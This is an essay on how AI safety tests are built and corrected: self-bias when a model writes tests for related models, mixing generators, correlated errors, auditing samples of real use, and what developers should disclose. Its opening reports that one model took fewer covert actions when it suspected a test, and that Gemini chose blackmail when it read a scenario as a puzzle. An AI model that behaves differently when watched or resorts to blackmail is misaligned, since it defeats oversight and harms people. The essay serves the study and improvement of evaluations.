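A test scenario that looks artificial can make a model seem either more or less safe than it is. Gravity7's *The Evaluative Other*, an essay on how models respond to being judged, contrasts two findings. In 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that a model took fewer covert actions when it reasoned that it was in a test. In 2026, researchers at Google DeepMind found that Gemini took more unethical actions when it read an artificial scenario as a puzzle or a hacking contest. In one case, it decided that blackmail was the puzzle's solution.

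Developers may also underestimate how common recognition is. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists this possibility among the limitations of its own assessment.

### Why the generator is hard to isolate

These studies can't show whether the failures were missed because models wrote tests for related models, since none of them changed the generator while keeping everything else the same. In the sabotage audit, the same automated process staged the situations, scored them and summarised the results, and the error was in the summary. In Anthropic's search for incidents, the missing transcripts already existed. Self-assessment involves no generator, because real users write the requests.

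The other sources also differ from the tests in several ways. The UK institute's test used a different task from Anthropic's audits, allowed internet access and had weaker safeguards. If a model fails that test but passes an audit at Anthropic, any of these differences could be the reason. Deployed models face real users over long periods, so they have far more chances to fail.

A missed failure also does not show that another generator would have caught it. A team of people, or a model from a rival company, might also have left out link shorteners. To show that it matters whether the generator and target come from the same model family, researchers would need to give a Claude model and an unrelated model the same instructions, have each write the same number of scenarios, and run both sets on the same Claude target with the same judge. They could then count how many known failures from real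 use each set reproduces.

Suppose scenarios written by Claude reproduced 8 of a Claude model's 20 known failures, and scenarios written by an unrelated model reproduced 14. The unrelated model might be a better test writer, so the researchers would have to repeat the comparison on a target from that model's family and see whether its advantage shrank. They would also need a list of failures from a source other than Claude's own monitoring, which would leave out any failure Claude doesn't recognise.

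## Corrections and what each can repair

A simple way to dilute one model's habits is to have several models write the test. Yuan and colleagues, who measured self-bias in mathematics, language understanding and common-sense reasoning, also built a remedy along these lines, called SILENCER. It has four steps:

1. Each generator lists attributes that a question could have, such as its topic, and possible values for each. Every generator then receives all the lists and merges the best entries into its own before writing any questions.
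2. A generator picked at random rewords each question without changing its meaning.
3. All the generators answer every question. The model that wrote the original label receives their answers and reasoning, and can revise the label.
4. The final test takes more questions from the generators whose tests seem least biased.

The last step has to estimate bias without a human-made test, so it uses agreement among the tests instead. It starts with equal weights and averages each model's scores over all the tests. It then weights each test by the correlation between its scores and those averages, counting negative correlations as zero. The new weights give new averages, and the calculation repeats until the weights settle.

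The table shows the effect of adding the steps for two of the three subjects. The correlations are between models' scores on the generated test and their scores on a human-made one.

| Method | Self-bias, mathematics | Correlation, mathematics | Self-bias, language understanding | Correlation, language understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One generator | 0.121 | 0.79 | 0.080 | 0.68 |
| With steps 1 to 3 | 0.100 | 0.84 | 0.052 | 0.71 |
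| With an equal mix of generators | 0.022 | 0.92 | 0.008 | 0.80 |
| With a weighted mix | 0.014 | 0.94 | 0.001 | 0.83 |

Across all three subjects and two ways of generating questions, average self-bias fell from 0.113 to about 0.01, and the average correlation rose from 0.655 to 0.833. The method used about 30% more tokens, the units of text that developers pay for.

### Why mixing works, and for whom

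Most of the improvement came from mixing the tests. In mathematics, the three steps that change individual questions reduced self-bias by 0.020, equal mixing reduced it by another 0.078, and the weights by another 0.008.

Mixing questions from several models works largely by averaging out each model's advantage on its own questions. Suppose that seven equally good models each score ten points too high on their own test. In an equal mix of the seven tests, each model has this advantage on a seventh of the questions, so all seven gain about 1.4 points and tie, as they should. An eighth model that is just as good but wrote no questions finishes about 1.4 points behind, so a mixed test can still be slightly unfair to models that didn't help write it.

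More generators dilute the bias further. An equal mix left a self-bias of 0.031 with three generators and 0.008 with seven. Writing more questions did not change the equal mix's self-bias, as the covariance formula predicts. The weights also need several generators to help much. With three, they reduced self-bias only from 0.031 to 0.030, because it is hard to tell from three tests which one is the outlier.

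Weighting generators by agreement can reduce a safety test's coverage of a risk that only one generator includes. Suppose six generators leave out hidden ingredients and the seventh includes them. The seventh test would rank the models differently, so the method would treat it as the biased one. If its scores had a correlation of 0.40 with the average and the others had 0.95, the seventh generator would supply 6.6% of the final questions instead of an equal share of 14.3%.

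Xu and colleagues also note that these strategies are meant for tasks with verifiable answers, such as mathematics. But whether a reply about self-harm is safe is often a matter of judgement, and seven models could agree on a label because their developers trained them on similar policies.

### When the generators share mistakes

Using several generators helps only to the extent that their mistakes differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one leaderboard's questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would match a third of the time. Models from the same developer tended to make similar mistakes, but so did large, accurate models from different developers.

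In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), Goel, Strüber and colleagues measured the similarity between models, correcting for the agreement expected by chance. They found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, and that judges favour models that make mistakes similar to their own. A developer who replaces a related judge with a rival company's best model may therefore gain less independence than the change of company suggests.

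Checking a model's labels against other models' answers sometimes improves them only slightly. SILENCER's label-checking step raised the share of correct labels from 87.7% to 89.2%, as judged by o3-mini. The model that wrote each label had seen answers from six other models, yet the number of wrong labels fell by only about an eighth. The other models may have made the same mistakes, or the model may have kept its own answer too often. Results varied among Yuan and colleagues' generators. Claude 3.5 Haiku's labels improved from 83.3% to 88.4% correct, while Gemini 2.0 Flash's got slightly worse.

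Shared omissions are harder to fix than shared wrong answers, because there is no question for another model to correct. Suppose each of seven generators has a 70% chance of leaving out hidden ingredients. If their omissions were independent, all seven would leave them out only 8% of the time (0.7⁷). If the generators had learned from similar text and always left them out together, the chance would still be 70%, the same as with one generator.

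A developer could choose generators based on which errors they make rather than who made them. The developer would run the candidates on cases that people had written and labelled, then pick models that fail on different ones. This would still leave out any kind of case that those people had not thought of either.

### Filtering for variety

If a generator's own habits give it an advantage, removing its most repetitive output should reduce that advantage. Xu and colleagues found that it did in tests of translation from Bemba and Aymara. They rated each text's repetitiveness by how closely its short character sequences matched those of the five most similar texts by the same model.

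Xu and colleagues' comparison of the most and least varied quarters overstates the filter's effect, because a developer without the filter would have an ordinary mix of texts, not the most repetitive quarter. Using the most varied quarter instead of a random one reduced the advantage a model gained by writing the test from 0.21 to 0.17 places for Gemini and from 0.24 to 0.20 for GPT-4.1. For Claude, an advantage of 0.05 places became a disadvantage of about the same size. By Xu and colleagues' own figures, this was the largest change of the three, though they describe the effect as more modest for Claude.

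The filter takes little compute, since it only requires generating extra text and the similarity calculation needs no model. It also makes the cases less repetitive, so each adds more information. But it can only select from what the generator wrote, and even Claude's texts, the most varied of the three models', had a narrower vocabulary than the human-written texts in the same languages.

Similar spelling is also a poor guide to similar content. A filter would keep two questions about warfarin if they had almost no words in common. It would probably help even less with English safety prompts, because the models' English texts showed no distinctive pattern to remove.

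Another model could rewrite the questions instead. Xu and colleagues suggest this for future work but warn that the rewriter could add its own biases. The rewording step in SILENCER gives an idea of the likely effect. On its own, it reduced self-bias from 0.121 to 0.107 in mathematics and from 0.080 to 0.076 in language understanding, and made no real difference in common-sense reasoning.

### Swapping the generator

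None of these methods measures the initial self-bias. A developer can measure it by having one model from each of two families take the tests generated by both families, as in the comparison proposed earlier. The table gives invented failure rates for this design, with a third test from an unrelated generator.

| Who wrote the test | Model A's failure rate | Model B's failure rate | A's lead over B |
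|---|---|---|---|
| Generator from A's family | 2% | 5% | 3 points |
| Generator from B's family | 6% | 4% | −2 points |
| Unrelated generator | 4% | 5% | 1 point |

The diagonal of the first two rows contains each model's result on its own family's test. Comparing the two models on the same test accounts for that test's difficulty, and comparing A's lead across the two tests accounts for A's general quality. Model A leads by 3 points on its own family's test and trails by 2 on B's, so the choice of generator changes A's lead over B by 5 points.

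With only two generators, we can't tell how much of the 5 points is A's advantage and how much is B's. The unrelated generator separates the two, provided it favours neither model. Compared with its 1-point lead for A, A's family test overstates A's result by 2 points and B's family test overstates B's by 3. Measuring each family's self-bias therefore takes at least three generators and two target models. *ROLECONFLICTBENCH* had two versions, so it was one generator short.

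Yuan and colleagues produced a larger table of this kind, with seven models as both generators and targets. It shows how other problems can be mistaken for self-bias. The models that had probably trained on the human-made questions looked worse than expected on nearly every generated test, whichever model wrote it. Self-bias would instead appear on the diagonal, where each model takes its own test, as a result out of line with the rest of its row and column.

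The design can also cancel out some judging errors. If the judge is equally lenient towards model A on every test, A's lead rises by the same amount in each row and the 5-point difference doesn't change. A judge that is lenient only when it detects its own family's style in both the question and the reply would still distort the result.

Safety tests need more cases than translation tests because safety failures are rare. Xu and colleagues found that 200 texts were enough to detect self-bias in translation, where every text produces a ranking. If each of the invented tests by related generators had 1,000 cases, the 5-point difference would have a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way. Detecting a 1-point difference would take roughly 6,500 cases per test. Running both models on the same cases narrows the margin somewhat if they tend to fail the same ones.

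A developer could add rows for an older version of the target model and for a group of human writers, to see whether self-bias fades as the generator becomes less closely related to the target. But if all the generators leave out hidden ingredients, every figure in the table will be too low and the diagonal will look normal.

### Weighting by what users ask

Correcting the remaining errors requires information about real use. Yu and colleagues suggest multiplying the rate at which a model complies with each kind of harmful request by the share of real requests of that kind. They illustrate this with Claude 3 Haiku, an older model, taking refusal rates from a benchmark and the shares from a collection of real chatbot conversations. Two of their published results don't follow from their formula, so the last column here gives results recalculated from their figures.

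| Kind of request | Refusal rate | Share of real requests | Expected unsafe replies per 100,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 97.8% | 0.05% | 1.1 |
| Hate and toxicity | 95.1% | 0.14% | 6.9 |
| Violence and extremism | 80.6% | 0.79% | 153 |
| Sexual content | 84.8% | 5.93% | 901 |

The model refuses requests for sexual content more often than requests about violence, but the weighted figure for sexual content is almost six times as high (901 versus 153) because users ask for it much more often. The figures count replies regardless of how much harm each one does, so the higher figure isn't necessarily worse.

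This correction takes little work for a developer that already sorts its traffic by type. It repairs the balance between categories, but that is only enough if the test cases in each category are like the real requests. A test of medication advice might have the right share of questions about drug combinations and still give a wrong result if all of them were about warfarin.

### Auditing a sample of real use

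A more direct method is to have people check some real conversations and use their findings to correct a cheap judge's score on many more. This is called *prediction-powered inference*. *Statistical Inference with LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Data* (Hou and Wang, 2026) discusses it alongside older survey methods that combine predictions with a smaller sample of observed answers.

Suppose the judge scores N conversations and people check n of them, chosen at random. Let s_i be 1 if the judge marks conversation i unsafe and 0 if not, and let y_i be the same for the human reviewers. The corrected failure rate is:

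corrected rate = (judge's rate on all N) + (1/n) · Σ (y_i − s_i)

The second term is how much too low or too high the judge was, on average, on the conversations people checked. Those conversations are a random sample, so the judge's rate on them equals, on average, its rate on all N. The judge's two rates cancel and leave the reviewers' rate, so the estimate is right on average even if the judge is poor.

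In an invented example, the judge marks 1.2% of 50,000 conversations unsafe. Human reviewers also check 1,000 conversations and mark 2.9% of them unsafe, while the judge marks 1.3%. The corrected rate is 1.2% + (2.9% − 1.3%) = 2.8%. A developer with a limit of 2% would have passed the model if it had used only the judge's figure.

A better judge makes the estimate more precise. Suppose that 11 of the 13 conversations the judge marked unsafe really were, and that it missed 18 other unsafe ones. The 95% interval around the corrected rate then runs from about 1.9% to 3.7%, compared with about 1.9% to 3.9% using only the reviewers' 2.9%. The judge's scores on 50,000 conversations therefore add only about as much precision as 400 extra human reviews would.

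A judge that raises many false alarms can make the estimate less precise. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 were harmful, and Claude's self-assessment agreed with human reviewers as well as it agreed with the classifier that Zhang and colleagues used. Including Claude's scores in the formula would then make the margin of error about three times wider than leaving them out.

The usual solution is to multiply the judge's scores by a weight between 0 and 1 in both terms. The estimate is still right on average with any fixed weight, so the developer can choose the one that gives the smallest margin of error. For the self-assessment example, the best weight is about 0.07, which would reduce the variance (the square of the typical error) by only about 6%. Hou and Wang cite an experiment with human surveys in which a tuned weight improved precision by as much as adding up to about 14% more interviews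 in one case, while full weight made the estimate less precise than using the interviews alone.

### What the audit needs

The correction depends on how the developer picks conversations for review. Hou and Wang note that random sampling justifies applying the correction to everyone else, and that other samples need assumptions about how people got into them. A set of user complaints wouldn't work because it isn't random. The developer can check some kinds of conversation more often than others if it records the selection probabilities and weights the results, as R_LURE does for test cases.

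Reviewing 1,000 conversations at five minutes each takes about 83 hours. If a developer also used these reviews to improve the judge's instructions, the judge would probably make fewer mistakes on those conversations than on others, and the correction would be too small. Hou and Wang advise accounting separately for the human labels used to develop a method, correct its results and evaluate it.

The judge's overall rate can also be accurate when its rates for particular groups of answers are wrong. If it misses many dangerous answers about children's doses and raises false alarms about pregnancy, its overall rate could be nearly right because the two errors offset each other. Correcting the overall rate would not make the rate for either topic reliable, so each group that matters needs enough human reviews of its own.

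Even a good audit will miss rare dangers. A random sample of 1,000 conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a problem that occurs once in 10,000. With a million conversations a day, that problem would affect 100 of them. The reviewers also have to recognise the danger, so the audit needs experts in each subject, such as pharmacists for medication advice.

A new model has no real users before release, but a developer can replay recorded requests to it and have people review its replies. This works well for single questions but less well for long conversations, because a user who had received a different first reply might have asked something else next.

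### Estimating what nobody has found

Two sources that look for failures separately can give a rough idea of how many kinds of failure both have missed. Ecologists use the same approach to count animals they can't see. They catch some, mark and release them, then check how many animals in a second catch are marked.

As an illustration, suppose a generator finds 40 kinds of failure in a medication model and a team of pharmacists finds 30, of which 20 are on both lists. The generator found 20 of the pharmacists' 30 kinds, or two-thirds. If it also found two-thirds of all the kinds that exist, there are 60:

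estimated total = (40 × 30) / 20 = 60

Together the two sources found 40 + 30 − 20 = 50 kinds, so about ten remain. Even if every assumption holds, this estimate has a margin of roughly 11 either way.

The calculation assumes that the second source is no more likely to find a kind the first source found than one it missed. Correlated errors break this assumption. Suppose there are 100 kinds, 40 of which neither source can find. Of the other 60, the generator finds 40 and the pharmacists independently find 30, with 20 in common. These counts are the same as before, so the formula again gives 60, and the 40 missing kinds cannot be detected from the counts.

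If two related generators also found 40 and 30 kinds but had 28 in common, the estimated total would be about 43. They would have found 42 between them, so only one would seem to be missing. The more similar the two models' blind spots are, the more complete the test appears. The estimate can also be too high if the sources specialise in different subjects, because they then have little in common.

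The estimate is therefore most useful as a warning. It is probably too low when the sources tend to find the same things, so a high estimate suggests that even more kinds are missing, while a low one is weak evidence that the list is complete. A developer should compare sources that work as differently as possible, such as a generator and a random sample of pharmacy helpline calls, and must decide beforehand what counts as one kind. Treating every dangerous combination as a single kind would hide the difference between combinations involving warfarin and those involving a cold remedy.

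### What developers should disclose

Outsiders can apply few of these corrections unless they know how the developer made the test. Anthropic acknowledges in its November 2026 guide that calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means it scored better on tests that somebody built, and that the claim is only as sound as those tests. To judge such a claim, a reader would need to know whether the predecessor helped build them.

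Official guidance covers part of this. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* (2026), part of a series by an international network of government evaluators, asks anyone who uses a model as a judge to report the model's version, its instructions and how far people checked its decisions. It warns that a judge counting refusals may make systematic mistakes that skew the results. If a data set is too dangerous to publish, evaluators should still describe how they created and validated it.

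The guidance doesn't explicitly call for evaluators to name the models that wrote and filtered the cases. It does call for them to disclose conflicts of interest, but only those arising from their relationship with the developer. An independent laboratory with no financial ties could have one Claude model write a test for another, and its conflict-of-interest statement would be accurate without revealing this. Naming the generator would seldom help an attacker, so security is a weak reason to omit it.

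The Canadian AI Safety Institute also recommends confidence intervals for almost all results. For example, a score of 83 out of 100 has an interval from 74% to 89%, the range of scores to expect from other sets of similar questions. This is sensible, but another set from the same generator would probably have the same gaps, so the interval should appear beside a description of where the questions came from. Yu and colleagues also recommend that developers call a result an "observed frequency" instead of a probability of unsafe behaviour, because readers may assume a probability applies to real use.

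McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a related standard in *STREAM (ChemBio)* for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, so that the public can see what the tests cover, how developers run them and how the results affect decisions. The UK AI Security Institute lists related guidance from Singapore on building representative data sets and combining simple rules, model judges and human reviewers.

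A useful disclosure about a self-made test could be short. For the medication test, the developer might state that two pharmacists and the target model's previous version wrote the list of harms, and that the previous version drafted 3,000 questions. The developer would add that the target model removed 1,900 of them as harmless, that an unrelated model judged the replies, and that pharmacists checked 200 of that model's decisions. Readers would see that the filtering is the most worrying step. If the developer had kept the 1,900 rejected questions, pharmacists could read a random sample and count how many were dangerous.
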